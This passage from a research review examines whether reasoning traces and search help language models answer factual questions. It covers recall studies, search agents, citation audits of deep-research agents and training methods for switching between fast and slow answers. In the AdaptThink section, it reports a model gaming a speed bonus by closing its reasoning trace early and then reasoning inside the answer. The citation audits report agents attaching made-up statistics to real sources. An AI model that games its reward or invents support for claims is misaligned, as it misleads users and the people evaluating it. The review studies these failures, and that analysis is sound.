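Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure this for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a fact was stored, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about the fact that came next. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage. Two followed the direction of the source (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). They counted a model as knowing a fact only if most of its gradable responses to each of the four questions were right.

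The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly 26–34%. With thinking, the failures fell to 11–12%. Among facts that a reasoning model couldn't recall directly, thinking recovered 40–65% of those it had stored and at most 20% of those it apparently hadn't. This difference is good evidence that thinking works mainly by helping models recall facts they have already stored.

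Thinking helped most where direct recall was worst. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on facts from the least-visited pages and 11.3 on facts from the most-visited. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. Rarity alone is therefore a poor reason to skip slow reasoning, since a rare fact may still be in the weights. The test for whether a model has stored a fact requires the passage that contains it, so a live system can't run the test before deciding whether to switch to slow reasoning.

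Testing on Wikipedia facts also favours reasoning from memory, because developers are likely to train models heavily on Wikipedia. Models may lack a larger share of the facts needed for SimpleQA, since its questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Models can't have learned about invented concepts in training, and *PhantomBench* reports that reasoning models often failed to abstain on these at higher rates than smaller general-purpose models did. Other differences in how the models were trained could explain that result.

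Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how a reasoning trace can help with a question that has no steps to work through. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's real trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% with this filler. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so some of the benefit came from the additional computation. Results improved with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

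The researchers call a second effect factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. They then removed the statement that revealed the answer, supplied the remaining facts as context and switched reasoning off, and the model still answered correctly. Filler of the same length didn't have this effect.

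Gekhman and colleagues emphasise results for up to 100 attempts per question, counting a question as solved if any attempt is right. By that measure, reasoning helped all three of their models on both tests. But a user receives one answer and has no answer key for picking the right attempt out of 100. For single answers, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified, less than two points above the filler, so the content of the reasoning seems to have added little there.

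Priming can also mislead a model when the facts it recalls are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in the traces. On SimpleQA Verified, traces whose facts were all correct led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. This result supports Zhao and colleagues' account of invented support and comes from a much larger sample. Keeping only traces with verified facts would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but the verification used web search, so this isn't a gain from memory alone.

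A third study, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026), helps explain why research on recall and research on hallucination seem to disagree. Ma and Hewitt tested gpt-oss-20b, the model whose hallucinations rose most in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Reasoning raised its accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%, with traces that averaged only 94 tokens. On SimpleQA, it answered 3.5% of questions correctly with reasoning. With accuracy this low, almost every additional answer it attempts will be wrong. Reasoning can therefore help the model a lot on common trivia and do considerable harm on obscure facts.

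Ma and Hewitt then trained the model on TriviaQA questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Its accuracy rose to 70.0% on TriviaQA but reached only 4.1% on SimpleQA. The reward favoured guessing over abstaining, as accuracy-only scoring does. The paper doesn't count false answers separately.

Training can also improve recall without any slow path. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for correct answers given without a reasoning trace. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, even though the facts tested were not in its training questions. Asking the untrained models to reason step by step helped less than training did, and less consistently, while a vote among 32 fast answers added very little. Before training, many of the newly recovered answers had appeared only occasionally in repeated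 samples, which suggests that the models had stored the facts but ranked them below wrong answers. SimpleQA was again the exception, as none of the three models improved meaningfully on it. If training brings more stored facts into the fast answer, a slow path that works from memory will have fewer errors to correct.

For well-organised knowledge, prompting a model to recall facts in a few guided steps seems to provide much of the benefit of a long reasoning trace. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked models what medical codes mean, such as 57.95, which stands for replacing a urinary catheter. Reasoning models tended to work down from the chapter to the block of codes and then to the code itself. DeepSeek-R1 beat the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 by 23.7 points when prompted only for an answer, and by 7.5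 when both models were prompted to go through the hierarchy first. These were multiple-choice questions, so some of the improvement may come from ruling out options.

### The same model with a search tool

In their last experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini more compute, both with and without access to documents. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, each combining several obscure clues. For one question, the model had to identify an animated film from the 1980s through the author of a 2023 article, who shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

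Without search, the model wrote nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest. Its accuracy didn't change, and its hallucination rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. With search, more compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucinations from 16.6% to 8.0%. The model answered slightly more questions (61.0%, up from 57.8%), and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 29% to 13%.

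The information limit is higher when the model can search a document collection $O$, because $I(A;\hat p \mid c)$ becomes $I(A;(\hat p, O) \mid c)$. More compute also allows more searches, so the result doesn't separate the effect of thinking about evidence from the effect of finding more of it.

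## Slow reasoning with retrieval

A search tool can make a model more accurate than its memory alone allows, but only if the system finds the right document and uses it to change the answer. Retrieval can lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, or to cite a real page for a statement that the page doesn't support.

### From a question to evidence

An invented example is the question "Where was the engineer who designed the Karsten Bridge born?" An encyclopedia page on the bridge names the engineer, Marta Velden, but not her birthplace. Her own page gives it as Osterby.

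The slow path splits this question into two subquestions, who designed the bridge and where that person was born. The model turns a subquestion into a query for a retriever, a program that ranks passages by shared words or similar meaning. It reads the top few passages, then decides whether it has enough information to answer. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) describes the standard loop, in which the model writes some reasoning at each step and picks one of three actions: search again, answer, or summarise the history so far to save space. Most systems also cap the number of rounds.

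Sources may disagree. For example, a local newspaper might give Velden's birthplace as Lund, contradicting other sources. Many systems leave the model to resolve such conflicts, but *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) sets explicit rules for a system that judges claims. A judge model rates each passage as for or against the claim, and a program then checks the verdict. The program accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if at least one passage was rated that way with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and "supported" also requires the evidence to cover everything the claim asserts. If some passages support the claim and others contradict it, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". For a claim about what somebody said, a second model call checks the speaker, the statement and the time.

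The same system can return "not enough information", which is a form of abstention. Most of the question-answering systems below have no such option.

### Three designs on the same question

A plan-first system such as PRIME writes both subquestions before it searches, but "Where was that engineer born?" contains no name to search for until the system has answered the first subquestion. Some planners leave gaps to fill later. PAGER, one of the systems compared in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026), starts from an outline with empty slots and fills them through repeated searches. A plan can keep the system from skipping half the question, but if the plan is bad, it misdirects every later search.

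An interleaved system decides what to search for next after reading what it has already found. It reads the page on the bridge, writes "Marta Velden designed the Karsten Bridge", and searches again with her name. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example, a question about which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. A search on the question alone finds a page that doesn't name the country. The system first has to learn that a company called Mack Rides built the roller coaster, then search for the company. If the system writes a false sentence, that sentence can become the next query.

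An answer-first system begins with a guess, say Ribe, and has the model justify it in a chain of short statements: Jonas Holm designed the Karsten Bridge, and Holm was born in Ribe. The system then searches for each statement. The first search finds the bridge's page, which lists Velden as the designer and so reveals the mistake. The second finds Holm's page. If Holm and Velden ran a firm together, his page may mention that she came from Osterby, in which case the system can answer. If the two never met, no retrieved passage gives her birthplace, and a system that searches only once has no better answer than its guess.

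### Interleaved search: fewer invented facts, not always fewer wrong answers

Most search agents descend from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which the model writes a thought, takes an action such as looking up a Wikipedia page, reads the result and repeats. The paper tested this method by prompting PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. On HotpotQA, the model's exact-match score with ReAct was 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% it reached by reasoning step by step from memory. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, it scored 60.9% with ReAct and 56.3% from memory.

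They then read 200 HotpotQA traces, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each of the two methods, and labelled the causes of failure by hand.

| Cause of a wrong answer (%) | ReAct | Reasoning from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0 | 56 |
| Reasoning error, including repeating the same step | 47 | 16 |
| Search found nothing useful | 23 | n/a |
| Answer right but worded differently from the reference | 29 | 28 |

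In this sample, search eliminated invented facts as a cause of wrong answers, but other failures replaced them. Not counting answers marked wrong only for their wording, each method still failed on about half of all questions. Some of ReAct's failures were runs that ended without an answer, which is better for the user than a false one, but the table doesn't list these separately. Among correct answers, 14% of the traces from memory contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% for ReAct.

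Yao and colleagues also built an early fast-then-slow system. It sampled 21 reasoning traces without retrieval and searched only if no answer won a majority. It scored 64.6% on FEVER, compared with 60.4% for majority voting alone, but on HotpotQA the gain was less than one percentage point.

IRCoT, Trivedi and colleagues' method, alternates between writing one sentence of reasoning and running a search that uses that sentence as the query. With GPT-3, it retrieved 11 to 23 percentage points more of the relevant paragraphs than a single search did on four tests. Answer F1 rose by 7 to 13 points on three of them. On the fourth, retrieval improved by 21 points but the answers did not improve, probably because GPT-3 could already produce those facts without retrieval. Trivedi and colleagues also checked the reasoning by hand for 40 questions from each test and found 50% fewer factual errors in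 the best case. This is one of the few direct counts of false statements in this literature.

The benefit of interleaving is less certain than its popularity suggests. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on planning tasks to how closely the prompt's worked examples resemble the task, and finds no benefit from the interleaving itself. Planning differs from question answering, but smaller models often do badly with interleaved search on factual questions too.

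### Training a model to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs using the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model family, the same retriever and three passages per search. One design, Search-o1, lets the model search while reasoning and, as Sengupta and Wang describe it, passes on only the most relevant parts of what it finds. The table gives exact-match scores in percent.

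| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| One search on the question | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
| IRCoT | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 23.9 |
| Search-o1 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 20.6 |
| Trained to reason, no search | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1, trained to search | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

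Without training, both interleaved methods scored lower on average than a single search, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA they scored lower than answering directly. The single search also lowered accuracy on that test. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect for two other models. With one search, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 25.4% to 21.2% on the test and GPT-4o-mini fell from 34.6% to 29.2%, as graded by a language model. A search on the whole question often finds passages about only one of the people or films involved.

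Search-R1 learned by trial and error. The model could issue a search query at any point, and the software inserted the results into its text. The model earned a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Training excluded the inserted passages so that the model wasn't trained to imitate them. When Jin and colleagues stopped excluding them, the average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

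Searching accounts for only part of the 25-point gain over direct answers. Similar training without a search tool reached 27.6%, and an exact-match reward may teach a model to answer in the short form that the test requires. But the rest of the gain is large, and it extends to tests such as MuSiQue that supplied no training questions.

R1-Searcher divides training into two stages. In the first, the model earns half a point for searching at least once and half a point for correct formatting, whether or not its answer is right. In the second, the reward for searching ends and the model earns the F1 score of its answer, minus two points if the formatting is wrong. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B reached 74.6% on HotpotQA, compared with 39.8% with a single search and no training. On MuSiQue, which again supplied no training questions, it reached 28.2%, compared with 9.8%.

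Neither reward gives credit for "I don't know", and R1-Searcher's F1 reward gives partial credit for some false answers. When a search finds nothing, guessing can therefore earn these agents more reward than abstaining, just as it can for models without search. Neither study counts abstentions, so the accuracy gains don't show how often the trained models give false answers when the evidence is missing.

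### Answering first: the study by Sengupta and Wang

Sengupta and Wang argue that small models are poor planners, and that their first guess, even when false, tends to lie close to the truth. Their system works in four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-7B answers at once, under an instruction to give no explanation.
2. It justifies the answer as a few triples of the form "subject, relation, object".
3. A retriever fetches the five best passages for each triple and removes duplicates.
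4. The model receives the question, its guess, the triples and the passages, looks for flaws and gives a final answer.

They tested it on 500 questions from each of three multi-hop tests. The results are again exact match in percent.

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answer only | 25.4 | 14.2 | 2.6 | 14.07 |
| One search on the question | 26.8 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 17.27 |
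| Search-o1 | 19.4 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 12.33 |
| Answer first, all four steps | 29.6 | 20.8 | 10.2 | 20.20 |
| Guess and triples hidden in step 4 | 23.0 | 13.0 | 7.2 | 14.40 |
| Confident fast answers released | 30.4 | 18.13 | 7.2 | 18.58 |

The full system got 44 more of the 1,500 questions right than a single search did, a small difference but probably not due to chance. Search-o1 and three planners, including PAGER, did worse than the fast answer alone. Their results support the claim that a 7B model struggles to direct a long search, but are weak evidence about larger models. In the PRIME study, Search-o1 reached 63% on 2WikiMultiHopQA with a 70B model.

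The baselines may also be weak. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 29.9% on HotpotQA with one search, compared with 16.4% for one search and 20.8% for the full system in this study. The two studies used different passages, prompts and question samples, which could also explain the gap.

Sengupta and Wang count how many fast answers slow reasoning improved and how many it made worse, which most studies of this kind don't do. I used their counts to calculate the last column below, which shows the score of a system that always chose the better of the fast and slow answers.

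| Test | Right in both modes | Corrected | Overturned | Net gain | Perfect switch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 82 | 66 | 45 | 21 | 38.6 |
| HotpotQA | 49 | 55 | 22 | 33 | 25.2 |
| MuSiQue | 9 | 42 | 4 | 38 | 11.0 |
| All | 140 | 163 | 71 | 92 | 24.9 |

The slow path changed 71 of the 211 correct fast answers to wrong ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, these losses offset two thirds of the gains from correcting wrong fast answers. A good rule for deciding when to use the slow path could therefore have scored almost five points higher than always searching.

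Sengupta and Wang tried a rule that released the fast answer whenever a confidence score based on token probabilities exceeded 0.05, which let 650 of the 1,500 questions skip the slow path. Average accuracy fell from 20.20% to 18.58%. It rose by 0.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the slow path did the most harm, and fell by about 3 points on each of the other tests. Sending the same number of questions to the slow path at random would have averaged about 17.6%, so the confidence score added about one point, nearly all of it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Even that gain may be overstated, because Sengupta and Wang seem to have chosen the threshold on the test questions.

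Most of the released answers were wrong. On MuSiQue, the fast mode got only 13 questions right in total and the rule released 227 fast answers, so at least 214 of those did not match the reference. Across the three tests, at least 439 of the 650 released answers did not match.

These results don't give a true hallucination rate, because exact match rejects some right answers and the prompts don't give the model the option to abstain. If the model always answered, the share of answers that didn't match the reference fell from 86% with the fast answer to 80% with the slow path.

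### When a wrong guess helps

One HotpotQA question is which conference the college football team of Justin Bannan, a former NFL player, currently belongs to. The model first guessed the Big Ten, on the grounds that Bannan had played for Penn State, a Big Ten school. The search found one page with the information that he played for Colorado, and another with the information that Colorado left the Big 12 for the Pac-12 in 2011. The model then changed its answer to the Pac-12, which matches the reference answer.

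The guess was wrong, but the triples built around it included Bannan's name and the idea of a team joining a conference, which was enough to find both pages. A single search on the question found only the first page, and the model then answered "Big 12" from memory. The study counts that answer as a failure, though it is correct today because Colorado returned to the Big 12 in 2024. The system that found both pages gave an answer that its source supported but that is now outdated.

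The method fails when the model can't produce a guess. When asked about a 1940 film in which a certain actor appeared, the model couldn't name one and filled its triples with placeholders. The retriever had nothing specific to match and returned passages about a different 1940 film, which the model then attributed to the actor. A guess must share a person, place or work with the truth for the retriever to find useful passages.

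Sengupta and Wang's results cast some doubt on whether better documents explain the gain. When they hid the guess and the triples from the final step, the average fell to 14.40%, below the 17.27% for a single search on the question, and the score was lower on all three tests. This suggests that the passages found through the guess were no better than those found through the question, unless the changed prompt caused the drop. Much of the benefit may come from letting the model keep its guess when the evidence is inconclusive. Showing the guess alongside passages from an ordinary search would test this, but they didn't report that experiment.

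### How retrieval fails

The earliest errors come from poor search queries. Almost a quarter of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful, and Yao and colleagues found that the model had trouble recovering. Sometimes it repeated the same thought and search until it ran out of steps.

Retrieved documents can also lead a model to abandon a right answer, as happened on 71 questions in the answer-first study. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites ClashEval, an experiment in which models gave up correct prior knowledge for incorrect retrieved content more than 60% of the time. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) examines a harder case, documents that look credible but support a false conclusion. The study produced 5,933 of these test cases and kept only those that several models had consistently recognised as misleading. Research agents could still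 adopt the false conclusions in their reports. A model that spots a misleading document when asked about it may not question the same document during a long task.

One defence is to make the draft answer hard to change. *CounterRefine* (2026) describes a system that searches for evidence against its draft and revises it only if the model can quote a passage that supports the new answer. A program checks that the passage and the new answer share words, and for questions about dates or numbers it also looks for a matching year, month or figure. If any check fails, the system keeps the draft. This should preserve some right answers, but also some wrong ones.

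Anchoring, which PRIME's designers observed in their own system, means keeping a wrong draft despite the evidence. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) tries to prevent this by hiding the draft. As *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) describes it, the model writes questions to check its draft and answers each in a separate call that includes neither the draft nor the other answers, and then a final call brings everything together. One remedy in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) takes less compute. It tells the model that the earlier reasoning may be outdated and that the evidence should prevail.

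Hiding the guess lowered the score of Sengupta and Wang's system by almost six points. But their test gave no credit for abstaining, so falling back on a guess could only help. When the search fails, that fallback gives false answers to users who would rather hear "I don't know".

### Do the citations support the claims?

"Deep research" agents are the most extensive form of slow reasoning with retrieval. They run dozens of searches and write a long report with citations. An early mistake can spread through the report. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) finds that errors often emerge when an agent repeatedly reuses a weakly supported claim as evidence.

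Researchers usually audit these reports by checking whether the cited page supports the sentence that cites it. This measures faithfulness to sources rather than truth, since a supported sentence may repeat a source's error and an unsupported one may still be true. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results that vary widely. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

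In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine commercial configurations 303 questions, 168 about public controversies and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and judged whether each listed source supported each statement, making about 80,000 comparisons. A statement counts as unsupported if no listed source supports it. The table covers five deep research modes and GPT-5's ordinary web search.

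| System | Relevant statements without support (%) | Citations that support their statement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 produced far fewer unsupported statements in its slower mode than in its quicker one. You.com and Perplexity produced more in their slower modes than in their ordinary search modes, where 23–47% of statements were unsupported.

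The most extreme figures may be unreliable. An average Perplexity report had about 30 statements, of which about seven were relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those were unsupported, the average report would have well under one supported relevant statement. Yet it also had about six citations, 58% of which were accurate. Either nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, or some of the judgements were wrong. The judge's ratings of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also left out the roughly 15% of cited pages that were unreadable, for example because of paywalls, so a statement that relied on one of them would count as unsupported.

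A newer audit, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on 130 research queries. A program paired each claim with its citation, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A judge model assessed whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant. The pages supported the claims less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. For one open model, the figure was 24%. A reader who follows a working link to a relevant page could easily assume that the page supports the claim. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may lower the scores of models that cite sparingly.

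Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 (%) | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average drop was 42 percentage points. Onweller and colleagues attribute it to information overload, but more searching may also lead a model to write more claims, and more specific ones. They don't give the number of citations behind each percentage. A report with 20 claims at 80% support would contain 16 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, while one with 100 claims at 58% would contain 58 and 42. Growth in the number of claims may explain why the finding seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' result on BrowseComp-Plus, where more searching reduced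 wrong answers. Each BrowseComp-Plus question has one short answer, so extra evidence doesn't add claims that could be wrong.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences to the agent that introduced them. They examined the three top-ranked open systems on DeepResearch Bench, using 20 of its tasks. In each system, some agents search and take notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A judge model compared sampled sentences with the material the agent had received, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

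| System | Sentences whose citations support them (%) | Errors that are hallucinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7 | 31 |
| MS-Agent (ModelScope) | 28.5 | 11 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 95 |

A hallucination here is a sentence that the agent's own material doesn't fully support. The other errors are mostly missing or incomplete citations for sentences that do have support. If each faulty sentence has one error, hallucinations make up roughly 13% of the sentences that need a citation in AI-Q, 8% in MS-Agent and 88% in TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent therefore probably has fewer invented claims than AI-Q, but its citations are far worse, partly because its reports sometimes cite internal notes instead of the original pages. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model than those that write the other two reports, and it often attached a made-up statistic to a real source.

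In AI-Q, 3.8% of passages copied from a single page were wrong or misleading, while 70.8% of sentences in the notes that combined several pages contained a mistake. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the notes. On 50 tasks, the share of sentences with supporting citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that were accurate rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. A one-line instruction not to use information without a citation also raised the share of sentences with supporting citations by about five points. Neither five-point gain is certain, because the standard errors on that share are about four points.

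An agent can also avoid unsupported claims by leaving things out. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents, and the best of them, Claude Opus 5, scored only 57% for coverage of the expected material.

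## Training one model to answer in both modes

Search-R1 and R1-Searcher learned when to search because training rewarded them for right answers. The same kind of training can teach a model when to write a reasoning trace, so that one model gives both fast and slow answers and chooses between them. Most research on this aims to save computation on math problems. In the main study of factual questions, learning to choose a mode barely improved accuracy, and training that made the slow answers more reliable helped more.

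### One set of weights, two kinds of prompt

A reasoning model such as Qwen3 writes its trace between an opening marker and a closing marker. To get a fast answer from the same weights, the software puts both markers in the input with nothing between them. The model then predicts the text that normally follows a finished trace, which is the answer.

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes models with effort levels or token limits. With all of these controls, a user or a separate program sets the mode. A small change lets the model choose instead. The software supplies only the opening marker, and if the model's next token is the closing marker, the model answers fast. Any other token starts a reasoning trace.

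### AdaptThink: a bonus for answering fast

In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train this first token. They began by testing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty. On the three easiest levels, the model was about as accurate without a trace as with one. They therefore wanted it to answer fast as often as possible without becoming less accurate than the original model, which always wrote a trace.

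They combined the goal and the condition into one score for each sampled answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$A(x,y) = \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is fast}] + R(x,y) - \bar R_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

$R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar R_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's average over 16 attempts at the same question. The bonus $\delta$, normally 0.05, goes to fast answers only. Training makes answers with high scores more likely. Averaged over many attempts, it favours the fast mode when

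$$\bar R_{\text{fast}} + \delta > \bar R_{\text{slow}} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar R_{\text{fast}} + \delta > \bar R_{\text{ref}}.$$

The first condition is the net-gain rule for escalation, where $\delta$ is the accuracy gain a slow call must exceed. Suppose the slow mode solves a problem 90% of the time and the original model 88%. If the fast mode solves it 87% of the time, fast answers score 0.04 on average and slow ones 0.02, so the model learns to skip the trace. If the fast mode solves it only 80% of the time, fast answers score −0.03, so the model learns to write the trace.

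The original model almost never skips its reasoning trace, so early training would have almost no fast answers to reward. Zhang and colleagues solve this by forcing the first token so that half of all training attempts are fast and half are slow.

The table gives their results for the 7B model. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 olympiad-level problems.

| Test | Original, always slow (%) | Original, always fast (%) | AdaptThink (%) | Fast answers chosen by AdaptThink (%) |
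|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 85.1 | 91.0 | 99.6 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 80.6 | 92.0 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5 | 24.2 | 55.6 | 6.3 |

Responses were 40% shorter on average, and the model learned to think more on harder tests. Some of the accuracy gain must have come from better fast answers rather than good choices of mode. On GSM8K, the trained model answered fast 99.6% of the time and still beat the original fast mode by 5.9 points, and slow answers to the remaining 0.4% of questions could account for at most 0.4 points. With a 1.5B model, setting the bonus $\delta$ to zero gave the largest accuracy gain, 5.5 points. A bonus of 0.05 reduced the gain to 2.4 points and shortened responses by 53%, and a bonus of 0.1 left the model slightly less accurate than the original.

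Zhang and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the 7B model answered fast on 16% of questions, and its accuracy barely changed, from 63.4% to 63.6%.

As a side effect, the score trains the model to use the fast mode on questions it can't answer correctly in either mode, because a wrong fast answer scores $\delta$ more than a wrong slow one. This saves computation, but "I don't know" scores no higher than a false answer.

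A model can also earn the bonus without being fast, by closing its trace at once and then reasoning at length in the answer. AutoThink, a related method reviewed in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), had this problem after its first stage of training. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) found that AutoThink's nominally fast responses on AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its slow ones. AdaptThink mostly avoided this problem. Words such as "Wait", which suggest continued reasoning, appeared in 4.2% of its 7B model's fast responses, up from 0.9% before training.

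Ning and colleagues compared mode-switching methods under the same conditions. Training Qwen3.5-9B to switch modes cut token use by 12% to 65% and kept accuracy within one or two points of the untrained versions of the same strategies. AdaptThink and another router, rebuilt for this model, used 18–21% fewer tokens than always thinking, roughly half the reduction that the AdaptThink paper reports for its own models. They were also a few points more accurate than always thinking, but that baseline was weak, since never thinking also beat it (42.4% against 40.9%). All five tests were in mathematics, science or code, and none measured factual recall.

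### Thinker: a separate reward for each stage

AdaptThink chooses a mode before it has an answer. In *Thinker* (2025), Chung, Du and Fu train one model to answer first, then check the answer and revise it if necessary, all in a single conversation.

| Stage | Token limit | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast thinking | 1,000 | Answer the question concisely | 1 if right |
| Verification | 6,000 | Say whether the fast answer is right | Weighted, for a correct verdict |
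| Slow thinking | 6,000 | Find a different answer | 1 if right |
| Summarization | 1,000 | Restate the successful slow reasoning briefly | For reaching the same answer in the style of a fast one |

Each reward applies only to its own stage, so a good slow answer can't reinforce a careless fast one. In ordinary training, a correct final answer reinforces the whole response, including any unnecessary steps.

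The verification reward needs weights because a model could otherwise do well by approving every fast answer. If fast answers have recently been right with frequency $p$, a correct "yes" earns $1-p$ and a correct "no" earns $p$. With $p = 0.8$, always approving and always rejecting both earn an average of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, while a perfect verifier earns 0.32.

The summary earns 1 if it leads to the same answer as the slow reasoning, plus a small term that grows with the probability the model would give that summary as a fast answer:

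$$\text{reward} = \mathbf{1}[\text{answers match}] + c \log P(s \mid q).$$

Here $s$ is the summary's text, $q$ is the prompt from the first stage and $c$ is 0.001. The second term discourages an answer with no steps. This stage runs only in training and is meant to turn successful slow reasoning into better fast answers.

During training, the model moves on to slow thinking only when its fast answer does not match an answer key, so the slow stage always starts from a wrong answer. In use there is no key, and the model moves on when it judges its own fast answer to be wrong. The slow prompt states that the first answer is incorrect. If the model has rejected a correct answer, that statement is false, and the model never saw such a case in training.

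Averaged over the tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 27.3% after Thinker training and 25.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 51.0% and 45.9%, respectively. The fast stage of the Thinker-trained Qwen model alone scored 25.2% using fewer than 1,000 tokens, nearly as high as the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

In an earlier version of the paper, whose scores differ slightly, Chung and colleagues removed the summarization stage. Fast accuracy fell from 26.8% to 24.8%, but the slow stage compensated and final accuracy didn't change. They also gave the trained DeepSeek model fast answers from an untrained copy to use in the later stages, and final accuracy dropped from 49.8% to 36.3%. When the fast answers came from a partly trained copy and were right only 28.9% of the time, final accuracy was still 49.2%. The slow stage can evidently make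 up for mediocre fast answers but not for very poor ones.

The gains were measured in small models, on tests that are nearly all mathematical. A mathematics problem usually contains the information needed to check an answer, but a question about a date or a name often doesn't.

### What thinking changes on factual questions

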